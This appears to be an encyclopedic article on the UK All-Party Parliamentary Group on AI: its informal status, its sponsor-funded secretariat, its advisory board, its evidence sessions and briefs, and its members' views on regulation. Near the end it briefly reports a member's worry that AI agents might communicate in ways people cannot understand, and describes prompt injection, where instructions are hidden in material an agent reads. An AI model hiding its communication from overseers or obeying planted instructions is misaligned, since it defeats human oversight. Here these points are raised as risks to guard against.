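# The UK All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI)

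## What the group is, who runs it and who pays for it

The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) is an informal group of British MPs and peers from several parties. It began work in January 2017. Its members meet in Parliament several times a year to question speakers from companies, universities, public bodies and charities. The Big Innovation Centre, a think tank, organises the meetings and publishes reports on them. Outside organisations pay the Centre for this work, and many also send a representative to a board that advises the group on its programme.

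### Status in Parliament

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is a voluntary association of members of both Houses. *All-Party Parliamentary Groups*, by the House of Commons Committee on Standards, describes such groups as informal, cross-party and not official parliamentary bodies. Members set one up because a subject interests them, and neither House appoints them to it.

Unlike an APPG, a select committee has members appointed by one or both Houses and the power to call for witnesses and documents. The government is expected to reply to a select committee's reports, by convention within two months, but no minister has to answer a report from an APPG. The Committee on Standards, itself a select committee, held an inquiry into APPGs. It published a report on governance and regulation in April 2022 and a later one with final proposals, and the government's response to the final proposals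 came out on 6 July 2023, according to the publications list on UK Parliament's *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* page.

Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, co-founded the APPG AI and also chaired the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, according to the author note for his book *Living with the Algorithm*.

The group's publicity overstates this status. The secretariat's web page, Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat*, calls the group "the only permanent, authoritative voice within the UK Parliament" on AI. But an APPG has no authority to speak for Parliament, and it has to form again after every general election. An autumn 2024 brochure, APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes the Centre as "appointed by the UK Parliament", but according to the group's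 entry in the official register, sponsors pay the Centre to act as secretariat.

### Founding and officers

The Big Innovation Centre says the group came out of an extraordinary general meeting in 2016 and began in January 2017. It entered the Register of APPGs, Parliament's published list of these groups, on 29 March 2017, according to *Artificial Intelligence APPG*, a page on Parallel Parliament, an independent website that copies parliamentary data. Stephen Metcalfe, then Conservative MP for South Basildon and East Thurrock, became an officer the same day. He and Clement-Jones led the group together until 2024.

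An APPG's officers are the MPs and peers its members elect to run it. The APPG AI's programme from September 2023 lists seventeen, including six Conservatives, four Labour members and the Bishop of Oxford as treasurer (APPG AI, 2023). Fifteen officers left on 13 December 2023, and by May 2024 Parallel Parliament counted four. New rules for APPGs had come into force eight weeks before the departures. Sir Chris Bryant, who chaired the Committee on Standards when it drew up the rules, told the Commons that every group should have a limited number of officers with full responsibility for running it (exchange posted online by Christopher Chope, a Conservative MP, as *Chris Requests Broader Availability of The Guide On APPG Rules*). The timing suggests that the APPG AI cut its list to comply.

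The general election of July 2024 ended the group in its existing form. The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Registration Form for All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2017) explained after an earlier election that a group must hold an inaugural meeting before it can appear in a new parliament's first register. The best evidence of when the APPG AI returned is *APPG Register Changes* (2026), a comparison of successive editions of the official register by the civic technology charity mySociety. It shows that the group met on 21 October 2024 and registered its secretariat's help on 6 November. An earlier comparison, mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* (2024), counts 138 groups that joined the register between the editions of 9 October and 20 November 2024, and the APPG AI was very probably one of them. The third-party site Parallel Parliament still showed the entry of 30 May 2024 long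 afterwards, but only because its page was out of date. The group's next annual general meeting took place on 26 January 2026, almost four weeks before the deadline in the register.

Metcalfe left the Commons at the 2024 election, and Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, replaced him as co-chair alongside Clement-Jones. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP who had joined as vice-chair that January, stayed on, and Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative, became the other vice-chair. APPG AI's June 2026 brochure, *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*, still lists all four in these posts. It also lists two honorary vice-chairs, Lord Taylor of Warwick and Baroness Uddin, and 43 other members, 30 from the Commons and 13 from the Lords.

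Clement-Jones is a co-chair, although the Committee on Standards says that a peer may hold any office in an APPG except that of chair. In practice, the register gives one MP the title "Chair & Registered Contact" and can list a peer alongside as "Co-Chair". In the Access to Justice group, for example, Catherine Atkinson MP holds the first title and Lord Bach is co-chair. Under the House of Commons' *The Code of Conduct*, the MP who is chair and registered contact must ensure that the group and any secretariat follow the rules. Of the APPG AI's two co-chairs, only Gardner is an MP.

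### The Big Innovation Centre and the route of the money

The Big Innovation Centre has been the group's secretariat, the organisation that does its administrative work, from the start. The Centre's duties in the 2023 programme include delivering the events, organising the publications, "advocacy and outreach", and managing partnerships. The May 2024 copy of the register lists the Centre's chief executive, Professor Birgitte Andersen, as the group's public enquiry point, and the programme gives her address to organisations that want to sponsor the group. The Centre also has its own business, and on the web page about the group it tells prospective clients that it can give them "access to the relevant people and purposeful activities".

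Sponsors pay the Centre, not the group. The Centre spends the money on research, publications, events, video recording, speakers, communications and what APPG AI calls "policy impact". The MPs and peers receive the Centre's labour, which the group declares in the register as a benefit in kind, meaning help provided as services. Parallel Parliament lists no direct financial benefits for the group.

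The declared figure is therefore an estimate of what the services are worth and does not show what any sponsor paid. Groups report it in bands £1,500 wide. Policy Connect (2024), which provides secretariats to several other APPGs, has published some of its reporting forms, and a later one gives a band for the estimated value of donated staff time in the reporting year ahead. The APPG AI valued the Centre's work at £90,001 to £91,500 for the twelve months from 21 October 2024. Split evenly among the nineteen organisations then behind the Centre, that would be roughly £4,800 each, but the register does not break the figure down.

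The table shows the organisations listed in the register as paying the Centre to act as secretariat. The names have changed a good deal. The first three rows come from Parallel Parliament, the October 2024 row from mySociety, and the 2026 row from mySociety's next register comparison.

| Period | Organisations paying the Centre |
|---|---|
| January 2017 to January 2018 | Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, Olswang, Oxford University, PwC |
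| January 2020 to January 2021 | Deloitte, PwC, Osborne Clarke, CMS Cameron McKenna Nabarro Olswang, Microsoft, Oracle, Blue Prism, Dufrain, Omni Telemetry, Megger Group, Rialto, Creative England, British Standards Institution |
| January 2024 to January 2025 | British Standards Institution, Brunel University London, CMS Cameron McKenna Nabarro Olswang, Deloitte, EY, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
| October 2024 to October 2025 | Deloitte, Ernst & Young, Osborne Clarke, CMS Cameron McKenna Nabarro Olswang, Santander, BT Group, Capgemini, Cognizant, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Duolingo, AMI Limited, Favom, Uptitude, WindWorkX, Brunel University London, Queen Mary University of London, Centre for the Governance of AI, British Standards Institution, Innovate UK |
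| January to October 2026 | None named |

The group's steadiest funders have been law, accountancy and consulting firms that advise other businesses on using AI. Deloitte appears on every list of funders, as does either the law firm Olswang or CMS, which Olswang joined in 2017. PwC paid from the beginning but is not on the October 2024 list. The software companies Microsoft, Oracle and Blue Prism were listed in 2020 but not in January 2021. None of the nineteen funders listed in October 2024 developed frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, but they included the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced systems.

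The register and APPG AI's own literature list different sponsors for 2023. The group thanked thirteen sponsors in its September programme, but seven of them (AMI, BT, Cognizant, Duolingo, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Innovate UK and Rialto) are missing from the register entry as Parallel Parliament reproduces it. PwC is in the entry but not in the programme. The entry dates from January, and sponsors may have joined or left since, so the mismatch alone is not evidence that anyone broke a rule. It does mean that neither document fully shows who was paying at a given time.

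### The 2026 entry

The secretariat benefit declared in 2024 ended on 20 October 2025. mySociety's comparison of the registers of 12 January and 23 February 2026 shows that the old benefit had been removed, leaving the group with none listed. Its next comparison shows a new benefit, added on 30 March, of secretariat services worth £49,501 to £51,000 for the period from 26 January to 20 October 2026. That is equivalent to about £68,000 a year, roughly a quarter less than before. The register lists no benefit for the three months between the two periods and contains no explanation for the gap.

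The 2026 entry names the Big Innovation Centre as the source but does not name the sponsors behind the sum. The group's entries from July 2018 and July 2019 also name only the Centre. The APPG AI's entry did not change between the editions of 18 May and 29 June 2026. The APPG on Data Centres had likewise named only the provider of its secretariat, but mySociety recorded that it amended its entry on 29 May to say that Google and ARK Data Centres were paying that provider, a consultancy. mySociety's comparison also shows that the Data Centres group's declared value rose from a band starting at £24,001 to one starting at £39,001.

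### The Advisory Board

Companies, universities and other bodies advise the group through its Advisory Board, whose members do not sit in Parliament. The board meets four times a year. According to the 2023 programme, its purpose is to comment on the group's output in each member's field and to "co-set strategy on topics", so it helps choose what parliamentarians hear about.

Sponsorship of APPG AI and a seat on its board evidently went together in 2023 and 2024. In 2023 the group wrote that representatives of its "Partner organisations" sit on the board, and the thirteen organisations on the board that year were the same thirteen it thanked as sponsors. The twenty organisations with seats in the 2024 brochure were the nineteen payers in the register and Onfido, an identity-verification company. None of these documents sets a price for a seat or makes payment a condition of one.

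The June 2026 brochure again lists twenty organisations on the board. Thirteen of them were paying in October 2024, including Deloitte, Santander, BT, the British Standards Institution and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The seven newcomers are Meta, the software companies IFS and Wazoku, the consultancy OC&C, the universities of Sheffield and Surrey, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The 2026 register entry names no sponsors, so it doesn't show whether the newcomers pay. Members may hope to use a seat to inform Parliament. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield Experts to Shape National AI Policy through APPG Advisory Board* says that Professor James Marshall and four colleagues would "provide evidence to Parliament".

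Individuals and smaller organisations could pay less to be associated with the group. A leaflet from about 2023, APPG AI's *All Party Parliamentary Group on AI* (2023), offers standard membership at £250 a year, with priority booking for evidence meetings and a listing as an "official Member". The Centre now invites people to become "Associates" on similar terms, and tells them about events before announcing them publicly. Neither title confers parliamentary membership of the group, which is open only to MPs and peers. The reports and the events calendar are free to all.

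### Outside funding and the rules

Arrangements like this raise the concern that an organisation with money can buy access to legislators that others do not get. APPGs have no formal powers, but mySociety's *New on TheyWorkForYou* (2025) calls them "key sites for lobbying, and for money to enter Parliament". An inquiry by the Committee on Standards found that risks arise mainly where groups take outside benefits, in cash or in kind, and that groups without such benefits carry less risk (*Committee announces new proposals to tighten rules and improve transparency*).

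In the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Responses to consultation on guidance* (2022), the Chartered Institute of Public Relations, the lobbyists' professional body, complained that some secretariats had used APPGs for commercial gain. It cited one that had tried to sell sponsorship of groups to outside funders. The institute's comments do not name that secretariat or connect the complaint to the Big Innovation Centre, though the Centre does openly sell sponsorship of the APPG AI.

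There is some sign that the group hears from sponsors. APPG AI's *How can Privacy Power the AI Revolution* (2026) lists four people who gave evidence at a session on privacy in June 2025. Three of them came from Deloitte, Osborne Clarke and Santander, all of which were paying the Centre at the time. One session is little evidence about the programme as a whole, and large firms with privacy specialists would be plausible witnesses anyway. But it does show that the roles of paying for the secretariat, advising on the programme and giving evidence overlap in this group.

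Defenders of the arrangement can point to disclosure, since the 2024 entry named all nineteen payers. The Big Innovation Centre, which is the secretariat, also says that it and the groups it serves have "always adhered to anti-lobbying and transparency guidelines", though this is its own account of its conduct. The range of people involved also makes the group less likely to side with one company, since its MPs and peers come from rival parties and its board includes the Future of Life Institute as well as Meta.

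APPG AI says it receives no support from the national budget or from taxes and relies on sponsorship and membership, so it could not have a secretariat on this scale without outside money. However, Innovate UK, which sponsored the group in 2023 and is listed as a payer in the October 2024 entry, is a public agency that spends taxpayers' money.

Parliament regulates these groups but does not ban outside support. The Commons first made rules on registering APPGs in 1985. It approved the current rules on 19 July 2023 (Hansard, *All-party Parliamentary Groups*, 2023). They took effect on 16 October that year and have applied in full since the start of the 2024 parliament. According to The Bench Report's *UK Parliament*, a podcast on parliamentary business, groups whose outside benefits exceed £1,500 have additional duties. The APPG AI receives far more than that. Every group must also hold an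 annual general meeting, keep enough registered members to qualify, and report most changes to its register entry within 28 days.

Not all MPs welcomed the change. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *All-party Parliamentary Groups Debate* (2023), the Conservative Tim Loughton feared that the new rules would deter groups from operating, partly for good reasons and partly for unintended ones. Sir Peter Bottomley, whom the APPG AI listed that September as a vice-chair, suggested that the minister read pages 55 to 74 of the Committee on Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023) and see how long it took and "how sensible it is". The guide had come out only the day before, and Chope complained that he had managed to get one copy but no more were available.

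Enforcement can begin with a complaint from outside. The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards, who investigates alleged breaches, found that the APPG for Boxing had broken the rules by failing to provide its secretariat's client list within 28 days of a request. The Commissioner also found that the group's register entry was inaccurate because it left out benefits in kind from the secretariat. The complainant wanted the kind of information that the APPG AI's register entry included in 2024 but did not include as of June 2026.

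## How evidence sessions work and what the reports contain

The group mainly holds evidence sessions, where invited speakers give short talks and answer questions. The Centre then publishes a brief containing the talks and a list of action points. The session of 20 January 2025, on AI in government and welfare, followed these steps.

### Planning a session and choosing speakers

The group's officers and the Centre organise the sessions, with advice on topics from the Advisory Board, and they plan months ahead. In its autumn 2024 brochure, APPG AI (2024) had already set the January date and four questions:

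- Where could AI make public services and welfare more effective, and with what risks?
- Where should the boundary lie between human decisions and AI?
- How could the public sector build trustworthy data systems?
- What safeguards should apply?

The same questions appear almost word for word in the published brief, APPG AI's *AI & Government* (2025). The only substantive change is that the question on safeguards no longer mentions public health.

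Speakers come by invitation, but neither the 2023–24 programme from APPG AI (2023) nor the 2024 brochure explains how the Centre chooses them. Six people spoke in January 2025.

| Speaker | Organisation | Organisation's tie to the group in autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Jon Atkin | Favom, a small technology company | Paid the Centre; Atkin sat on the Advisory Board |
| Rachel Astall | Beam, a social enterprise that sells AI tools to councils | None listed |
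| Morgan Rees | Capgemini, a consultancy | Paid the Centre; a colleague sat on the board |
| Cosmina Dorobantu | Alan Turing Institute and University of Oxford | None listed |
| David Fearne | Cognizant, an IT services company | Paid the Centre; a colleague sat on the board |
| Hugh Eaton | Ministry of Defence | None listed |

Half the speakers therefore came from organisations that were paying for the secretariat and advising on the programme. At a later session on privacy, in June 2025, three of the four speakers worked for sponsors. In January 2026, two of the five speakers at a session on future AI technologies came from IFS, which has a seat on the board, and Osborne Clarke, which the register listed as a payer for the year to October 2025. Across the three sessions, that is eight of the fifteen speakers.

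Three sessions are too few to estimate a rate for the whole programme. None of the group's documents offers sponsors a speaking slot in return for payment.

Four of the six speakers worked for organisations with something to sell to public bodies, including Beam, which was not a sponsor but had more than 100 government partners. Eaton was also a senior adviser to Boston Consulting Group. Nobody spoke on behalf of benefit claimants or a trade union, although Astall quoted social workers and residents who liked Beam's product.

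The meeting took place in a House of Lords committee room and lasted an hour and a half. The co-chairs, Allison Gardner and Tim Clement-Jones, chaired it. More than 70 people filled the room, according to the brief, which does not break down the audience. Its group photograph shows the speakers with four parliamentarians: the co-chairs, the Bishop of Oxford and Baroness Uddin. Professor Birgitte Andersen, the Centre's chief executive, was the rapporteur, responsible for writing up the meeting.

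### From the talks to the action points

The brief is 60 pages long. It begins with action points for government under ten headings, followed by shorter lists for six other audiences, including start-ups, frontline staff and the public. The speakers' statements come next, each with a summary and, in most cases, a separate list of proposals.

The main recommendations are that government should:

- use AI to cut paperwork and improve services, but keep people in charge of final decisions on welfare and human rights
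- require systems whose decisions it can explain, and audit them for bias
- make it easier for small firms to win public contracts
- train frontline workers and publish the results of pilot projects
- strengthen the centre of government so that it can manage large AI projects

Some of the brief's recommendations follow the evidence closely. Astall asked the government to endorse a "test and learn" model, in which public bodies try out tools safely, give frontline experience the same weight as technical expertise, and publish what they find. The brief recommends both the model and the publication of pilot results. Atkin complained that public bodies buy from familiar brands and that complex procurement shuts out smaller companies, and the brief recommends removing those barriers. Atkin had an interest in the change, since Favom is a small company and one of its sister companies runs a procurement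 framework for such firms.

Other action points lost important qualifications when the secretariat condensed the evidence. Dorobantu warned that projects to automate an entire government process often go badly and provoke a public backlash. She advised breaking a process such as a passport application into small steps, like checking a photograph, and automating the suitable ones. The list of proposals after her statement keeps this distinction, but the recommendation in the main list is simply to "automate administrative tasks such as passport applications and benefit eligibility checks". A minister who read only the opening pages could take this as support for the kind of project she had warned about.

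The same happened to Eaton's evidence on defence. He said that everyone would want to keep a human in the loop when a military system selects and strikes a target. But he doubted that this could last against a less scrupulous enemy and weapons operating at machine speed, and he suggested that "some principles need to be revisited". The corresponding action point calls for ethical frameworks in defence "ensuring human oversight in decision-making". That may well be the better policy, but it omits Eaton's doubt that such oversight could last.

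At least one of the brief's recommendations, support for open-source AI (software whose code anyone can inspect and reuse), is not in any of the six printed statements. It first appears in the secretariat's summary of Atkin's evidence. Someone may have raised it in discussion, since the brief is a selective record. According to a note near the front, it "exclusively contains crucial discussion elements; not all points are addressed".

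The brief also omits parliamentarians' questions and the speakers' answers, so readers cannot tell whether anyone challenged the speakers' claims, some of which needed checking. Astall said that Magic Notes, Beam's tool for drafting social workers' reports, saves each worker more than eight hours a week. He cited evaluations by councils and a University of Warwick team, but the brief gives no title or link for either. Astall added that 100,000 workers using the tool would save more than 7,500 years of time annually. At eight hours a week each, they would save about 41.6 million hours a year, which is roughly 4,700 years counted round the clock or more than 20,000 working years, and neither matches his figure. The secretariat repeated the 7,500-year figure, calculated a financial saving of about £2 billion a year, and wrote that the numbers "underscore the significant financial benefits" of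 such tools. In its 2023 programme, the group promised a public video of each session, where readers could look for any challenge.

Parliamentarians still heard useful things in ninety minutes. Dorobantu reported research showing that central government completes about a billion small administrative steps a year, of which AI could readily automate 120 million. Eaton pointed out that the government had accepted all 50 recommendations of its recent AI Opportunities Action Plan and then assigned 44 of them to one of its smallest departments. Practitioners can put points like these to legislators without waiting for a select committee to open an inquiry. Anyone can read the statements for free.

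### Whose recommendations they are

The cover information for the January 2025 brief lists the APPG AI as author and the Big Innovation Centre as publisher. It labels the document a "Parliamentary Brief", but Parliament did not commission or approve it. The brief records no vote on the action points and has no members' signatures. Andersen was the rapporteur, and the Centre's duties include producing the briefs. The action points are best read as the secretariat's summary of what invited speakers advised. They are not evidence of the views of the 45 MPs and peers listed at the back, including the two who chaired the meeting.

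APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026), the brief on the January 2026 session, makes the authorship clearer. In the preface, Andersen writes that the report "reflects the perspectives expressed during the session". The findings section often attributes views to the speakers and sometimes to "most speakers". But it also contains five priorities for national strategy, each introduced with "The UK should", and again there is no sign that members adopted them.

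The group did make a recommendation in its own name in its first year. A short findings document from December 2017 states that the group "recommends the appointment of a Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office" (APPG AI, 2017). The minister would coordinate the new AI bodies that the government was setting up, promote the technology across government and maintain public trust in it. The findings do not record a vote either, but unlike the 2025 action points, they present the proposal as the group's position.

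The document sets out six policy areas for the minister: data, infrastructure, skills, innovation and entrepreneurship, trade, and accountability. Its proposals include a national charter on the use of data, 5G and full-fibre coverage in every region, and lessons on AI at all levels of education. On accountability, the group wants organisations to answer for decisions made by the algorithms they use, with a system of audits to check them. Most of the rest of the document concerns the growth and adoption of AI.

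### Output since 2017

The first evidence session took place on 20 March 2017, nine days before the group entered the register. It addressed the question in the title of the resulting report, APPG AI's *What is AI?* (2017). The early publications, called theme reports, included written submissions from expert advisers as well as the evidence from the meeting. The first one includes a warning that its contents are not exhaustive and reflect the views of the people who gave evidence.

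Six more theme reports followed that year. Two were on ethics and law, covering automated decisions and the economics of data, and the others dealt with business models, governance, inequality and jobs, and international examples. The file for APPG AI's *Markets and AI-Enabled Business Models* (2017) is dated sixteen weeks after the July meeting, and the file for APPG AI's *Governance, Social and Organisational Perspective for AI* (2017) eleven weeks after the September one. But the January 2025 brief lists the month of the meeting as its publication date.

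The group counted fifteen events and ten publications in 2017. The events were seven evidence sessions, four Advisory Board meetings, two dinners and two receptions. The publications were the theme reports, a paper on trade, an essay by Clement-Jones and a submission to the Lords committee on AI. The group reported total participation of 1,309, but this figure counts replies to invitations rather than attendance. Wood's (2017) blog post *the super opportunities and super risks of super ai* described the reception in Parliament at which the group launched its findings.

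For later years the group's programmes give a count of planned sessions, which is weaker evidence than a count of meetings held.

| Year | Evidence sessions | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7 held | Findings document, December 2017 |
| 2023 | 6 listed, plus a discussion panel | Programme, September 2023 |
| 2024 | 8 listed, including a session with a minister | Brochure, autumn 2024 |
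| 2025 | 7 planned; the brochure had three more sessions without dates | Brochure, autumn 2024 |
| 2026 | 7 planned, plus two joint events | Brochure, June 2026 |

The group's schedule often changes. In 2024 it planned sessions on autonomous vehicles, manufacturing and AI hardware for dates between June and November 2025. It probably postponed them, as its latest brochure lists all three again for dates between October 2026 and March 2027, with much the same questions. A published brief confirms that the session planned for 26 January 2026 went ahead.

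Session topics have shifted from explaining AI towards its uses in particular sectors. Recent programmes have covered banking, law, smart cities, scientific research and spiritual life, and the 2027 calendar has sessions on education, national security and economic inequality. The group now promises at least six evidence sessions and four Advisory Board meetings a year, close to the pace of its first year, and has added special policy briefings.

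### Joint events

Some events are more like launches or receptions than inquiries. On 5 June 2025 the group held a breakfast on the House of Commons terrace with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, to mark 40 years of the office's work. Dawn Butler and Clement-Jones hosted it, and the Centre and the ICO organised it. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, launched the office's strategy on AI and biometrics there, which covers technologies such as facial recognition. He promised a statutory code of practice for organisations that use AI, and closer oversight of automated decisions in recruitment and public services.

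Speaking for themselves, Butler welcomed the strategy but warned that medical AI trained mostly on data about white men would serve other patients badly, and Clement-Jones called privacy a precondition for lasting adoption of AI. The event gave parliamentarians early access to a regulator's plans, but it was a poor setting for scrutiny because the regulator had helped to organise it and the hosts praised the strategy on the day. The introduction to the APPG AI brief wrongly says the meeting took place on 12 May in a House of Lords committee room, though the details beneath give the correct date and place.

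The group also planned a joint meeting with the APPG on Fusion Energy for 28 April 2026. The programme listed questions about how researchers use AI to develop fusion power, how much electricity AI will need, and when fusion might realistically supply data centres. Parallel Parliament's *Fusion Energy APPG* gives the partner group's purpose as speeding up policy change to help commercialise fusion and making the case for investment. Because that group promotes fusion, speakers who doubted that it would arrive in time to help would have been especially valuable, but the programme lists no speakers. The June 2026 edition still describes the meeting as a future event, so it does not confirm that the meeting took place.

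## What the group and its leading members say about regulation and frontier risk

The APPG AI has no recorded collective position on whether the UK should pass an AI law. The Big Innovation Centre's account of the group's work describes meetings, briefs and receptions but no agreed policy on legislation. The closest the group has come to one is its 2017 call for a minister for AI and audits of algorithms.

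Some later briefs argue a case. The opening pages of APPG AI's *AI in Military and Defence* (2025) set out a "central thesis" that Britain already has innovation and must industrialise it fast enough to protect its sovereignty and alliances. This thesis concerns defence capacity and takes no position on whether to regulate AI. The recorded views on legislation are those of individual officers, members and speakers.

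### The white paper session

The UK has no general AI law. In a 2023 white paper, the Conservative government proposed to leave AI to existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority. Each would apply shared principles, including safety, fairness, transparency and accountability, in its own field. On 6 February 2024, the government responded to its consultation on the plan. Saqib Bhatti, a junior technology minister, defended the response before the group on 26 February.

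According to APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024), Bhatti called the government's approach "principles based, regulator driven" and contrasted it with the EU's decision to legislate. The government had committed £10 million to improve regulators' skills and wanted their plans for AI by the end of April. It was also setting up a central function to keep regulators consistent, and would consult on a register of cross-sector risks. For the most capable models, it relied on developers voluntarily letting its AI Safety Institute test their systems.

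Bhatti accepted that binding rules would come eventually, but said that introducing them now "would risk derailing the progress we're making in innovation". His evidence was mostly praise from others. He said that an EU rapporteur who had worked on the AI Act had told him Britain got it right, and that DeepMind and Imperial College had also been supportive. DeepMind develops frontier models, so it would have been among the companies facing any new rules.

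Clement-Jones asked how the government could build testing, risk management and audit into AI standards "unless you mandate them in some shape or form". He doubted that regulators could hold anyone to account if they could only encourage compliance. Bhatti replied that the government would legislate or take other binding measures when the time was right, but "that time is not now".

Zoe Webster, BT's AI director, liked the principles but wanted the commitments from the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety to become mandatory "sooner rather than later". She also wanted AI developers, and companies that use AI, to report incidents. She said that suppliers trying to sell AI to BT struggled to answer basic questions about their own systems, and that companies unsure whether a model was safe kept it for internal use instead of offering it to customers. If she was right, some binding rules could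 speed up adoption, the opposite of what Bhatti feared. However, this was one company's experience, and BT, as a buyer of AI, would benefit from duties on its suppliers.

Yatin Mahandru of Cognizant doubted that publicly funded regulators could keep pace with companies able to outspend them. Professor David Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute and Queen Mary University of London, objected that the white paper treated all its principles alike. He wanted strict transparency and accountability requirements for organisations and more freedom for technical work. Bhatti declined to rank the principles. Leslie also complained that the debate had narrowed over the previous six months to AI safety.

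Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI asked what a legal regime for frontier models might contain. Bhatti did not outline one, but warned that the government "will not stand idly by" if developers stopped co-operating. Sarah Reynolds of EY asked about product liability, which the EU was extending to software. Bhatti called it an important and continuing discussion.

All six outside speakers, including Scott Steedman of the British Standards Institution, sat on the group's Advisory Board. Several wanted more binding rules than the minister did, though one might expect them to defend light regulation because many board members' organisations fund the secretariat. None of the six worked for a frontier developer.

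The published brief made no recommendations. It prints each speaker's points beside a summary by the secretariat, and the summaries are not always reliable. Webster's call for incident reporting appears as "instant reporting", and one summary describes the Bletchley commitments becoming mandatory for regulators, although she was talking about duties on developers and companies using AI. Co-ordination remained a weakness of the regulator-led approach. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that no single body co-ordinated AI regulation.

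### What officers and members want from the law

Clement-Jones has argued for legislation in the House of Lords as well as in the group. In a January 2025 debate on a data bill, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *42 Lord Clement-Jones debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, he regretted that an AI bill was not going through Parliament at the same time. He was supporting an amendment on inferred data, meaning what a company's software guesses about a customer from other information. He said such guesses can be wrong and can lead to discrimination or predatory targeting.

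Clement-Jones argues for safeguards partly on the grounds of growth. He told the Lords that without them, the public could turn against AI and hold back the government's ambitions for it. He argued similarly about digital identity services in the same debate, saying that periodic certification under a voluntary scheme was not enough and that Parliament should see the rules. He said the government preferred a light touch because it thought too much parliamentary scrutiny would slow innovation.

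Clement-Jones's own bill is much narrower than a general AI law. The Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill would have regulated the automated tools that public bodies use to make decisions. Its long title, as published by UK Parliament, includes requirements for public authorities to assess the impact of such systems and adopt transparency standards. Clement-Jones justified the bill by citing the unprecedented speed and volume of decisions that new technology makes possible, in a speech quoted by the Conservative peer Lord Holmes, who has an AI bill of his own. When introducing the bill, Clement-Jones drew attention to his registered interests as an adviser on AI.

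He had brought an earlier bill in the 2021–22 session. According to UK Parliament (2021), it also required impact assessments and would have created a minister for standards in algorithm use, an idea close to the group's 2017 proposal. Westminster Brief's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* dates the later bill's introduction to 9 September 2024 and its second reading to 13 December. The later bill got further than the first and reached the Commons, but its last recorded activity was on 7 February 2025, and a private member's bill falls if it has not passed by the end of a session.

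Viscount Camrose told the Lords that the Conservative front bench strongly agreed with the bill's aims, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. At a later stage, his colleague the Earl of Effingham repeated Camrose's concern that the bill "may be prescriptive", according to the same site. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the Labour minister, said the government understood the bill's intent but did not give it unqualified support.

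Camrose was the minister overseeing AI when Bhatti defended the voluntary approach. The APPG AI listed him as a member in February 2026, but not in June that year. In the January 2025 data debate, he agreed with Clement-Jones that the absence of an AI bill was "a matter of regret", but he opposed the amendment on inferred data. He said that collecting and supplying the information would cost businesses more as their models grew, at a time when AI could help generate billions of pounds for the economy.

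The Conservative officers at the white paper session were concerned with particular harms and did not ask for a general AI law. Dean Russell, then a vice-chair, asked who would be liable if someone used a company's AI tool to commit fraud or influence an election. He also worried that people did not realise AI companies might be collecting the ideas and images they put into chatbots. Stephen Metcalfe, then co-chair, said that people with malicious intentions might ignore regulation, and asked whether an organisation should check that information was what it appeared to be.

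The views of Allison Gardner, the Labour co-chair, are less clear from the group's own material. She co-chaired the January 2026 session, but the published accounts do not name the parliamentarians who asked questions. *Introducing the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI*, the group's 2026–27 programme, lists her as host of a breakfast with four regulators on 18 June 2026, about protecting consumers while encouraging the use of AI. She could host such a briefing whether she wanted a new law or preferred to rely on the regulators.

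### Yann LeCun and the question of an AI bill

Yann LeCun, the group's best-known witness on frontier AI, spoke online at its session of 26 January 2026. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. He had left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist about a month before the session and was now executive chairman of a start-up, AMI Labs.

LeCun argued that large language models handle language well but are poorly suited to the physical world of video, sensors, robots and industrial processes. He expected the next revolution to come from systems that understand that world as generally as language models deal with text. He also warned against imagining future AI as a more powerful version of today's. AMI Labs exists to build such systems, so he had a commercial stake in the prediction.

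*Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm CMS, describes parts of the discussion that the group's own brief leaves out, but omits the fifth speaker, Mark Taylor of the rival firm Osborne Clarke. According to CMS, LeCun said that people mistake fluency for intelligence, and that fearing superintelligence now "is like worrying about turbo jets in 1915".

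Some members were not reassured. An MP asked how parliamentarians could avoid being "hoodwinked" and protect the human race. Another question was whether AI agents might invent ways of communicating that people could not understand. Viv Kendon, a quantum physicist at the University of Strathclyde, answered that this problem was not new and that communication standards might deal with it. Mihaela van der Schaar, a machine-learning professor at Cambridge, suggested that agents might be safer because they come from different companies. A peer pointed out that the Lords had debated superintelligence twice in three weeks.

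LeCun conceded that the behaviour of many interacting agents would be hard to predict. He thought future AI would not consist of today's agentic models, because they are too difficult to control. Bob De Caux, chief AI officer at IFS, told the same meeting that industry was already using agents built around language models, and that their actions there can affect safety and public trust. He singled out prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. He recommended that every high-impact agent have a named operator, a record of its actions and a process for reporting incidents.

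LeCun's view of superintelligence therefore does not settle whether current models need controls. In June 2026, the government told the Lords that the AI Security Institute had examined Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for risks before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

LeCun stressed the danger of a few companies controlling information. He argued that most people will get their information through AI assistants and that every assistant will be biased, so societies need a variety of them, just as they need a variety of newspapers. He wanted governments outside the US and China to work together to support open models, which anyone can download and adapt. A member asked whether openness was enough when good training data was hard to obtain. LeCun proposed that each country keep its own data and use it to help train a shared model.

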